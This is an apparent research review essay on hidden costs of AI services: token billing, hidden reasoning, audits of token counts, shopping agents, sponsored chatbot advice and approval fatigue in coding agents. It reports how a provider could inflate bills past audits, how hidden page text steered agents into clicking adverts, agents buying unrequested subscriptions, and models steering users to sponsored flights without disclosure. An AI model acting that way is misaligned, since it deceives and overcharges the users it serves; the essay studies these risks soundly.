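At the $12 per million output tokens that Alavi and colleagues assume, a company that sent a million polite requests instead of a million blunt ones would save about $170. They estimate that the effect could be worth up to $11 million a month to OpenAI, but that is the difference between everyone being polite and nobody being polite, and it assumes that politeness affects all of OpenAI's traffic as it affected GPT-4-Turbo in this test. They don't show that OpenAI intended the effect. The experiment is more useful as an example of a cost that a customer could not discover from the bill, which lists the tokens in each answer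 but not how many a differently worded request would have produced.

### Paying for reasoning that stays hidden

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whose makers charged for the reasoning without showing it in full. Customers got a brief summary at most. The companies have reasons besides money to hide the reasoning. It is long and full of false starts, competitors could use it to train similar models, and it might help people get around safety measures.

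Hidden reasoning can make up nearly all of the bill. In tests of four OpenAI models, Sun and colleagues found that the reasoning was 25 to 46 times as long as the answer. If OpenAI's o3 model writes a 400-token answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, then at the 2025 price of $40 per million tokens, the customer pays 1.6 cents for the answer and 40 cents for the hidden reasoning.

In this case the company discloses the charge, since the hidden tokens appear in the total, but it conceals the work behind the charge. A shopper who doubts the sales tax on a receipt can multiply the price by the tax rate, whereas an AI customer knows the price per token but has to trust the company's count of the tokens.

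Customers can't easily estimate the quantity either. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which that model does show. On four kinds of task, the predictions came within 25% of the true length less than a third of the time.

Some agent services make costs even harder to see by selling credits. In 2025, the agent company Manus sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. To find out what one task costs, a customer has to convert work into credits and credits into dollars, without seeing most of the work.

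### The temptation to miscount

A provider could overcharge even for text the customer can read, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

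Competition could make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens, and earn as much per answer while attracting more customers. As in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, the provider could advertise a low price because it would make up the difference elsewhere.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. If two ways of splitting a word into tokens earn different amounts, the provider is tempted to report the more expensive one. To remove that temptation, every split must earn the same, including the split into single characters, so the price of a token must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, the customer is charged for eight characters for "Damascus" however the provider splits it, and can count them.

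A provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character without losing money on average. If it charges $10 per million tokens and its tokens average four characters, it would charge $2.50 per million characters. It would earn less on text with few characters per token, which includes much text in languages other than English. It would also lose money on a small share of answers.

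Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. It also wouldn't help much with hidden reasoning, because customers can't see the characters to count them.

Another option is to make providers publish the probability the model gave each token, so that odd splits stand out. In tests with a small Llama model, a provider under this rule could still overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could pick very unlikely tokens, but by only 0.28% when its choices were more restricted.

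### Auditing the count

Other researchers have tried to let an outside auditor check the token count without seeing the reasoning. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and turns each token and block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider then gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set, so the provider can't change the set later. The auditor inspects a sample and checks whether the blocks seem relevant to the answer. In tests, the system caught up to 94.7% of attempts to pad the count.

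In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then showed how a provider could get past CoIn and two other audits. They assume the provider wants to overcharge, runs the whole service, and can test false reports on a copy of the audit before submitting one. They also assume it acts alone and doesn't bribe the auditor.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | Largest average inflation without detection |
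|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of the hidden reasoning seem relevant to the answer | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the reported length is close to a prediction based on the question and answer | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Whether the counts for visible text look right in aggregate | 50.85% |

A provider can inflate a bill that should be $100 by 1,469%, to $1,569, just by appending copies of the real reasoning. The copies pass an audit because they are exactly as relevant as the original. An auditor could reject exact duplicates, but a provider that slightly altered each copy still achieved 687% inflation.

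With PALACE, the provider supplied some of the data used to train the auditor's prediction model. Hoque and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to expect long reasoning whenever an answer began with "Think harder". An auditor could avoid this by getting its data elsewhere. But rewriting answers in a longer style, which the provider can do without access to the training data, also raised the predictions by about 30%.

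Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) introduced the statistical audit in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* and say it is guaranteed to detect misreporting. The audit adds up evidence over many answers, so small underreports can cancel out large overreports. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to the reported count for every tenth answer and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 answers, the reported total rose by 50.85% without triggering the audit's alarm.

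That result looks less alarming when the token counts are compared with the length of the text. The figures imply that an honest response averaged about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 7,600 characters of English. A bill for 11,900 tokens would list more tokens than the text has characters, which a customer could catch by counting characters in a word processor. However, a cruder attack that added 2,000 tokens to every other answer would pass that check. The audit also missed it, at least when the auditor hadn't corrected for its own tendency to overestimate honest counts.

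### Has any company done this?

These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any company has done it. Hoque and colleagues tested the audits on public collections of reasoning text, not on anyone's bills. Artola Velasco and colleagues think the risk is real, and they give reasonable grounds for checking: sellers in other industries have exploited customers who couldn't check what they were buying, and many small AI providers have little reputation to lose.

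Some newer evidence from real services comes from *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests for providers that count a model's output honestly but secretly push it to write more. The test sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with added text intended to make the answer longer. An ordinary model writes much more the second time. A model that the provider is already pushing has less room to write more, so its answers lengthen much less. On four open models, the test caught about 85% of manipulated services and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest ones.

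Chen and colleagues then tried their test on 15 real services and flagged 7. The error rate in the trials would produce less than one false alarm among 15 services on average. But that rate comes from models whose instructions the researchers knew, and commercial services may differ from those models in ways that affect the test. The researchers also count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them. Their result suggests that several services lengthen their answers, but it doesn't show why.

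More reliable bills would need evidence that the provider can't make up. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the customer signs limits on spending and on the number of requests an agent may make to a model. The companies that handle each request sign a shared record of it, and an auditor checks the bill against these records, so a middleman can't charge twice for one request without the auditor noticing. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof ties the token count to the computation. The version with ordinary signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which few people would notice.

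Providers would have to agree to use such a system. Even then, an accurate receipt wouldn't show that the work was necessary. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens fixing its own mistake, the bill for those tokens is still correct. Jenkins suspected that much of his $1,000 paid for this kind of work, and none of these audits of the token count would have helped him.

### What people do when each attempt costs money

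There is little direct evidence on whether people use AI differently when they can see the cost. In the closest test, *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Wang and Lee (2026) analysed more than 1.8 million prompts from two image generators, Midjourney and BlueWillow. They compared how users' behaviour changed at Midjourney, which had ended its free trial, with how it changed at BlueWillow over the same period.

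Midjourney users who want a better picture can ask for random variations or rewrite the prompt to say more precisely what they want. After the free trial ended, users relied more on rewriting and less on variations. Some kinds of rewriting cost more than variations, so they weren't just saving money. Wang and Lee think users wanted more control over the result once each attempt cost something. Users still asked for variations, but mostly after they had narrowed down what they wanted.

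*Show the cost of each AI prompt*, in the newsletter Science Says, reports that more than 61,000 users spent 5% more time writing prompts and 8% less generating variants, with stronger effects among heavy users. These changes are modest but could add up for a company with thousands of employees.

Science Says describes the study as a comparison between visible consumption and seemingly unlimited use, and recommends showing people what each prompt costs. The study doesn't quite support that advice, because ending a free trial makes the cost more visible but also makes people pay. Chetty and colleagues isolated the effect of visibility by adding tax to price tags without changing what anyone paid. The free-trial study can't separate that effect from the effect of having to pay, so it can't provide an estimate of θ, the attention parameter.

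The evidence that users were happier is also indirect. The researchers inferred satisfaction from behaviour, such as requests for a larger version of an image, rather than asking users. People presumably make such requests when they like an image, but someone who pays for each attempt might also settle for one sooner. The findings may not carry over to code, where a user can often test whether the result works.

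An Oregon State University study comes closer to changing only what people think about. It suggests that AI systems are likely to reduce unnecessary use if they ask people to pause and consider the energy involved (Lundeberg, 2026, *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows*). But most users don't pay for that energy directly, so their reaction may not show much about how they would treat their own bill.

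A better test would keep prices the same and show a randomly chosen half of a service's users a running total of their spending. AI companies could run it cheaply, much as StubHub did with its ticket fees. They may not be eager to, since a running total that makes people more careful could also reduce sales.

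## What happens to prices when an AI agent does the buying?

An AI agent that does someone's shopping could make hidden charges count in the choice of what to buy. People overlook fees partly because adding them up is tedious, and software can add the cleaning fee to the price of forty holiday flats in seconds. Its user would then choose as if they had responded to fees as fully as to posted prices (a θ of 1), without looking at any fees. A toll tag doesn't have this effect because it pays tolls without comparing routes. If agents really shop this way, the comparison with taxes is misleading.

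There is some evidence that software can help. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in an online marketplace in which a shopping tool showed people prices with all fees included. The tool eliminated most of the overpayment caused by fees revealed late in the purchase. But people in the experiment still chose what to buy, whereas an agent that chooses for its user must also give the price enough weight and be working for the user.

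### How agents respond to prices

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see how agents choose. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers asked the agent to pick a good one for a typical person and randomly varied prices, ratings, labels and positions.

In the simplest test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts about 9% of the time. Agents made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

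When the products differed in several ways, the agents' price elasticity was between 1.6 and 2.2, which Allouah and colleagues describe as similar to that of human shoppers choosing between brands. This is consistent with the argument above, which only requires agents to respond to the whole price. The problem is that other factors also had a large effect on their choices. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it.

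Labels mattered too. This is how they affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and much more likely to choose those the shop itself recommended. Sponsorship could still pay off for a seller if it bought a place in the top row, since for Claude and GPT-4.1 that position helped a product much more than the label hurt it.

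Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

The mock shop showed every price in full and had no checkout, so the experiment did not test whether agents find hidden fees. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) used a messier site, a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website with its adverts, paywalls and cookie notices. The agents tended to stop at the first acceptable offer, and none read about a combined print and digital subscription one screen further down. But when asked for discount codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that subscription in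 eight of ten runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash in one and GPT-4o in none.

The same agents were sometimes careless with money. Nitu and colleagues asked them to find and enter a sweepstake, but didn't mention that entering required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought one in all ten runs, and Gemini did in seven. The researchers had supplied made-up card details, which an agent could reasonably take as permission to pay. But a person would probably have asked whether a chance to win a holiday was worth a newspaper subscription. The agents did not subscribe when a subscription would merely have helped them read an article.

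The bill also depended on the model. When agents could pick any subscription, Claude bought the cheapest one in 24 of 30 cases, while Gemini bought the most expensive digital one in 20 of 27.

Agents and people can also see different things on the same page. The agents ignored adverts that were only pictures. When the researchers added a text description outside the visible part of the page, the agents clicked on the advert in 29 of 30 runs. Someone watching the screen would not have seen the text that led to the click.

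These models are now old, and Allouah and colleagues found that newer versions made fewer basic mistakes. But updates don't necessarily remove the quirks. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### What an agent reveals about its user

An agent that reads every fee could still cost its user money by revealing to the seller how much the user is willing to pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent. They gave the buying agent one of six customer descriptions, ranging from a student on a tight budget to an audiophile who owned thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. The descriptions contained no dollar amounts, but the researchers had matched each to a maximum price between $50 and $500. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and estimated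 the most the customer would pay.

If one customer's intended maximum was $100 higher than another's, the estimate was also about $100 higher on average, a slope of 1.00. The slope was only 0.21 for other agents, which received just a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret, so their conversations revealed much less.

Removing details such as the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversation barely helped, and the slope was still 0.93. An agent that spends three messages discussing whether longer battery life justifies another $40 reveals a tight budget without mentioning one. Alavi and Nozari point out that the agent is doing what its user asked, which is to shop the way the user would.

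A seller with this information could offer each customer a different price. The customer would see the full price, with no hidden fee, but not the lower price someone else got. The experiment did not show this, because the seller's agent worked from a fixed price list and could only offer discounts of up to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The maximum prices were the researchers' assumptions about fictional people. Still, a user worried about this might do better to state a budget and say little else, though the suggestions would then be less suitable.

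### How sellers might respond

If agents stopped paying hidden fees, sellers would try to get the money back in other ways. Huang and Xiao simulated this in a car rental market, with language models playing the customers, their assistants and six rental companies.

The companies charged around $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to provide. They made up the difference with two fees, which they could hide in a twenty-clause agreement. Customers paid up to $15 if they returned the car without enough fuel, and up to $12 for an optional extra unless they cancelled it online before a deadline. An assistant could cancel the extra for customers, who still had to refuel the car themselves.

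Each market had 200 customers and ran for eight periods without assistants. Huang and Xiao then gave half of the customers an assistant and ran the market for another 24 periods. They never gave one to a tenth of the customers, to see what happens to bystanders. The companies could change their fees and daily prices, move a fee to the appendix, or make cancelling harder, for instance by requiring a phone call. They couldn't tell which customers had assistants. Huang and Xiao also ran copies of each market in which the companies couldn't change anything, to isolate the effect of the companies' response.

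These are the average results from the last eight periods of thirty markets, for assistants that could cancel the extra themselves:

| | Change in spending per customer per day |
|---|---|
| Customers with assistants, if companies can't respond | −$13.70 |
| Customers with assistants, if companies respond | −$8.70 |
| Customers without assistants, if companies respond | +$0.40 |

The companies raised the daily price by about $4.40 and cut both fees. These changes recovered a little over half of the revenue they had lost and reduced the savings of customers with assistants by about a third. In effect, the companies shifted charges from the hidden fees to the visible price. Toll authorities, by contrast, raised tolls as drivers stopped noticing them.

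Only $5.00 of the remaining $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from customers who would otherwise have failed to book a car and spent $120 on taxis. This happened to about one in seven customers without an assistant and almost none with one. Competition can't easily eliminate the $3.70 saving, because it doesn't come from avoiding a fee.

In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, guests who don't know about the extras subsidise those who do. Assistants could make this worse by helping more people avoid the fees, which would lead companies to raise the basic price for everyone. Huang and Xiao first ran a simulation with simple rules in place of language models, which predicted that customers without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation, they paid only $0.40 more, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30. Companies that dropped a fee dropped it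 for everybody, which offset the higher daily price.

That result is somewhat uncertain. In the first ten markets, customers without assistants paid $1.71 more, and the confidence interval just excluded zero. Huang and Xiao then added twenty more markets, as they had announced in advance, and the effect disappeared.

The effect also depends heavily on how the companies behave. When Huang and Xiao used a different language model for the companies, one that mostly followed a pricing tool's advice, nearly all fees disappeared. In six markets they announced that the tool would set the fees. The share of companies charging no fees rose from 19% to 89%, and the savings from having an assistant roughly halved because there was less in fees to avoid.

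The biggest problem is that the simulated customers don't resemble real ones. They read the terms on 82.5% of days, while studies that track real shoppers online find that between 0.1% and 1% open a licence agreement. Without an assistant, the simulated customers knew about the optional extra but cancelled it in time on only 36% of rentals, compared with 93% when an assistant gave advice and 97% when it could cancel the extra for them. Huang and Xiao conclude that assistants help by acting, not by reading, but that may be true only for customers who have already read the terms.

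One version used simpler customers who didn't read the terms. Half of the companies in it made cancelling difficult, and customers without assistants paid about $5.60 a day more. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, but this version may be closer to a real market than the main one.

Making cancellation difficult also worked well against assistants. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, customers with assistants canceled in time on just 13% of rentals. An assistant that could make phone calls would presumably do better.

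### When someone else pays for the assistant

The customers in this simulation had assistants that worked only for them. Many real chatbots also earn money from advertisers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show adverts below its answers to people on the Free and Go plans. Google sells adverts around its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and in some countries inside them. Microsoft sells adverts in Copilot. Meta AI helps people find products, but Meta doesn't say on its official pages whether sellers can pay to appear in the answers. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of adverts.

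OpenAI started testing adverts in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

A sponsor's influence on an AI's answer matters more than an advert below it, because the advert is fairly easy to ignore. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to act as flight booking assistants and suggested that they prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the models could suggest a sponsored flight or another that cost a little over half as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off.

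In a separate test of disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. So a model that usually doesn't favor a sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does.

In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label on the page made agents less likely to choose a product, but here the instruction came from the company running the assistant. An agent can steer away from other companies' adverts and still promote its own company's sponsors.

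Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show that many models would follow instructions to steer people towards expensive flights, not that any chatbot company gives such instructions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also warns against treating a model's recommendation as a loss to the user, because the user can reject it.

People don't seem to reject such advice very often, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

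| How the site promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Persuasion had a large effect, while a better position had little or none. The warning and labels did not significantly weaken the persuasion, much as telling people about a default usually doesn't weaken its effect. Without labels, only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot tried to hide its attempt to persuade them.

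It is harder to say whether these people lost anything. The books cost them nothing, and the sponsored ones were no worse on average because the researchers had picked them at random. When offered $1 instead of their book, people the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep the book as anyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change what people choose without their noticing, but it doesn't show that they end up paying more.

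*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test and found a simple defence. Adding a short request, such as one for a comparison table, could cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't suspect one.

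### Walmart's assistant

Some AI shopping assistants belong to the retailer, such as Walmart's Sparky. Critics often cite a 35% figure as evidence that Sparky gets people to spend more. Owens and Law (2026) write in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that shoppers who used Sparky "spent roughly 35% more" than those who didn't, and date the claim to an April investor call.

The call was in fact Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 19 February, and the claim was narrower. Bastian (2026), in *Walmart's Q4 Earnings Call*, quotes the chief executive, John Furner, as saying that customers who use Sparky have "an average order value that's about 35% higher" than other customers. Average order value measures the size of each order, not total spending, so someone who replaces two small orders with one large one raises it even if they spend no more.

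Furner was also comparing people who had chosen to use Sparky with people who had chosen not to. Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (2026) reports that about half of the people who use Walmart's app had tried it. Suppose some customers place $100 orders for the week's groceries and others place $40 orders for a few things they have run out of. People planning a week of meals have more reason to ask for help. If two thirds of Sparky's users place the large orders, but only a third of other customers do, the average order is $80 for users and $60 for everyone else. Sparky's users then spend 33% more per order, even though Sparky hasn't changed what anyone buys.

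In November, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reported a newer figure and presented it as an effect of using Sparky. A comparison of users with non-users can't establish that, however large the gap. Walmart could test whether Sparky causes the increase by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Even a real increase wouldn't prove that customers were worse off, since a good assistant might remind them to buy things they need, such as milk.

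### Whom a shopping agent has to serve

Under general American consumer law, companies that offer shopping assistants have much the same duties as ordinary sellers. They must not deceive people and may have to disclose that a seller pays them, but they don't have to look for the best deal. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) considers these duties inadequate because people are wary of a car dealer but not of a helper who seems to be on their side. In an FTC survey from around 1980, 72% of home buyers wrongly believed that a broker working for the seller represented them. Sparky's users could easily make the same mistake about whom it represents.

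Van Loo also doubts that disclosure is enough. A user who knows that an agent earns commissions still can't tell whether it made an honest effort. Disclosure can even increase trust, because people take it as a sign of honesty without realising that the law requires it.

Some human agents have stricter duties. Most insurance brokers must act with reasonable care, skill and diligence. Mortgage brokers used to earn more by steering borrowers towards loans with higher interest rates. After the crisis that began in 2007, more courts held that these brokers owed borrowers a duty of loyalty or a similar duty. Other laws ban the payments themselves. For example, a 1974 federal law prohibits unearned kickbacks in home sales.

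These approaches would have different effects on the agent that books a $180 hotel room for the commission when an equally good one costs $150. Under a disclosure rule, the guest would learn about the commission. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to book the cheaper room. A ban on such commissions would remove the reason the agent's maker has to prefer the expensive one.

Loyalty is the most attractive of these in principle, but it is difficult to enforce, as Van Loo acknowledges. People use agents because they can't or don't want to compare every offer themselves, which makes it hard for them to notice when an agent is disloyal. Van Loo describes a lawsuit against the shopping app Honey, which promised to look for coupon codes. The plaintiffs allege that it applied worse coupons when it received a kickback for them.

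Banning commissions is easier to check, but the makers of agents would then need another source of income, probably users. Van Loo points out that retailers make this harder by raising the cost of getting data. Amazon has used legal threats and technical barriers to block shopping tools from OpenAI and Perplexity. Even an agent that acts only in its user's interest can't compare prices it can't access. Companies that block agents usually cite privacy or security, but Van Loo suspects that these are often pretexts, because the same companies give many other outsiders access.

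As of August 2026, companies that build or deploy AI agents were not required to disclose their conflicts of interest and had no standard way to do so, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026). Owens and Law want these agents to have the same fiduciary duties as human agents, which would require them to act in the user's interest. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law doesn't yet have adequate tools for the hidden principals behind an AI agent, but that lawmakers and courts should adapt it rather than abandon it.

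A duty to the user might also fail to protect the payer. An employee on a business trip may prefer the $180 room because it earns more loyalty points. An agent that books it serves its user well, but the employer pays the extra $30.

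## Does asking for approval each time protect consent?

Asking for approval each time protects consent only as long as people read what they are approving. As the number of requests grows, many people start approving them out of habit, which AI companies and researchers call approval fatigue. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described it as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

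Most of the evidence comes from programmers approving commands. Two recent studies cover purchases, but nobody in them spent real money.

### What programmers approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally stopped to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

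This suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones, but plans and single requests also differ in other ways. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, and the user probably has opinions about it. A user who rejects a plan may only want to change one step. A single request often shows a line of code whose effects are hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that uninformative requests of this kind played a part in 31.

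A high approval rate can also be reasonable. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a careful reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

A better test is whether people stop dangerous requests. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews what the agent is about to do, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it would have let through.

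The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most requests, part of this drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Even early in a session, though, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain the misses. They may have brought the habit with them from their everyday work, or not understood the commands. They also weren't working on their own projects. People whose own files were at risk would probably have been more careful, but it is hard to say by how much.

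Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check, called auto mode, the default on most of its individual and team plans. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that people can't safely approve an action every few steps, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

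Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### When people stop wanting to be asked

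Many users respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission requests altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed.

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but people also have more reason to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop to ask, so the higher rate doesn't show that they were watching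 more closely.

Interrupting would have helped Branden Jenkins, whose token bill grew over a whole weekend. It helps less with a single purchase that can't be refunded.

An automated check often misjudges what the user has agreed to. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, sometimes because of a vague instruction to clean something up and sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by treating approval of one $30 taxi as approval of the next.

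Anthropic says that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with auto mode's check. People can still choose manual approval, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code.

Asking only about large decisions doesn't guarantee that people make those decisions themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an AI agent on a statistical problem. For each of several choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

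Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result makes approval of a plan weaker evidence that the user would have chosen it. Claude Code's users accepted 61% of plans, probably including some they liked and others that only sounded reasonable.

### Rules written in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the usual alternative to constant requests is automated review, which users can't always control. Another option is to let people write their own rules once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software.

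Each participant supervised a fictional assistant through a day of eighteen actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the participant had supposedly set. In the other seven, the assistant tried to go beyond those tasks, for example by adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused all eighteen actions. A second group had an automated reviewer that let eight necessary actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven extras. A third group first wrote four rules about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

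People who approved every action blocked 60% of the extra actions, compared with 54% for those with the automated reviewer and 40% for those who wrote rules. After adjustment, the gap between people who approved every action and those who wrote rules was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the automated reviewer group and the rule writers was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

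The rules decided very little, because 114 of the 140 told the assistant to ask first. When it did ask, people often said yes:

| Extra action | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven extra actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only people whose rule was to ask first. Anyone who had chosen "never" got no request, so those who remained may have been more willing to say yes. For spending, this selection can't explain the whole difference from the first group. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 31 had chosen to be asked about money, and 19 of them approved the insurance. Even if the other four had been asked and had all refused, 54% of the whole group would have approved it, compared with 35% of the people who reviewed everything.

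Approval fatigue doesn't explain the result either. The first group answered eighteen requests and the rule writers about eleven, yet the first group refused more. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the rules were already protecting them, but the study can't show why they approved more.

Some participants also changed their minds. Yan had asked them beforehand about examples of what an assistant might do. The rule writers later received 56 requests for extra actions they had said they would never want, and approved 24. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the rule writers, who let the most extra actions through. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a person's permissions are working.

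In the study, people approved many purchases outside the original task when asked. This doesn't show that they failed to consent to those extras or would regret them. Someone who reads an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has agreed to buy it, even if they never asked for it. The day was also imaginary, so approving the lounge pass cost participants nothing.

Another weakness is that Yan added participants to the rule group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

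Writing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but didn't save much time. Including the time spent on the rules, the total was 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people would write the rules only once. But a person who answers "ask me" to everything still has to make each decision later.

### When may an agent buy without asking?

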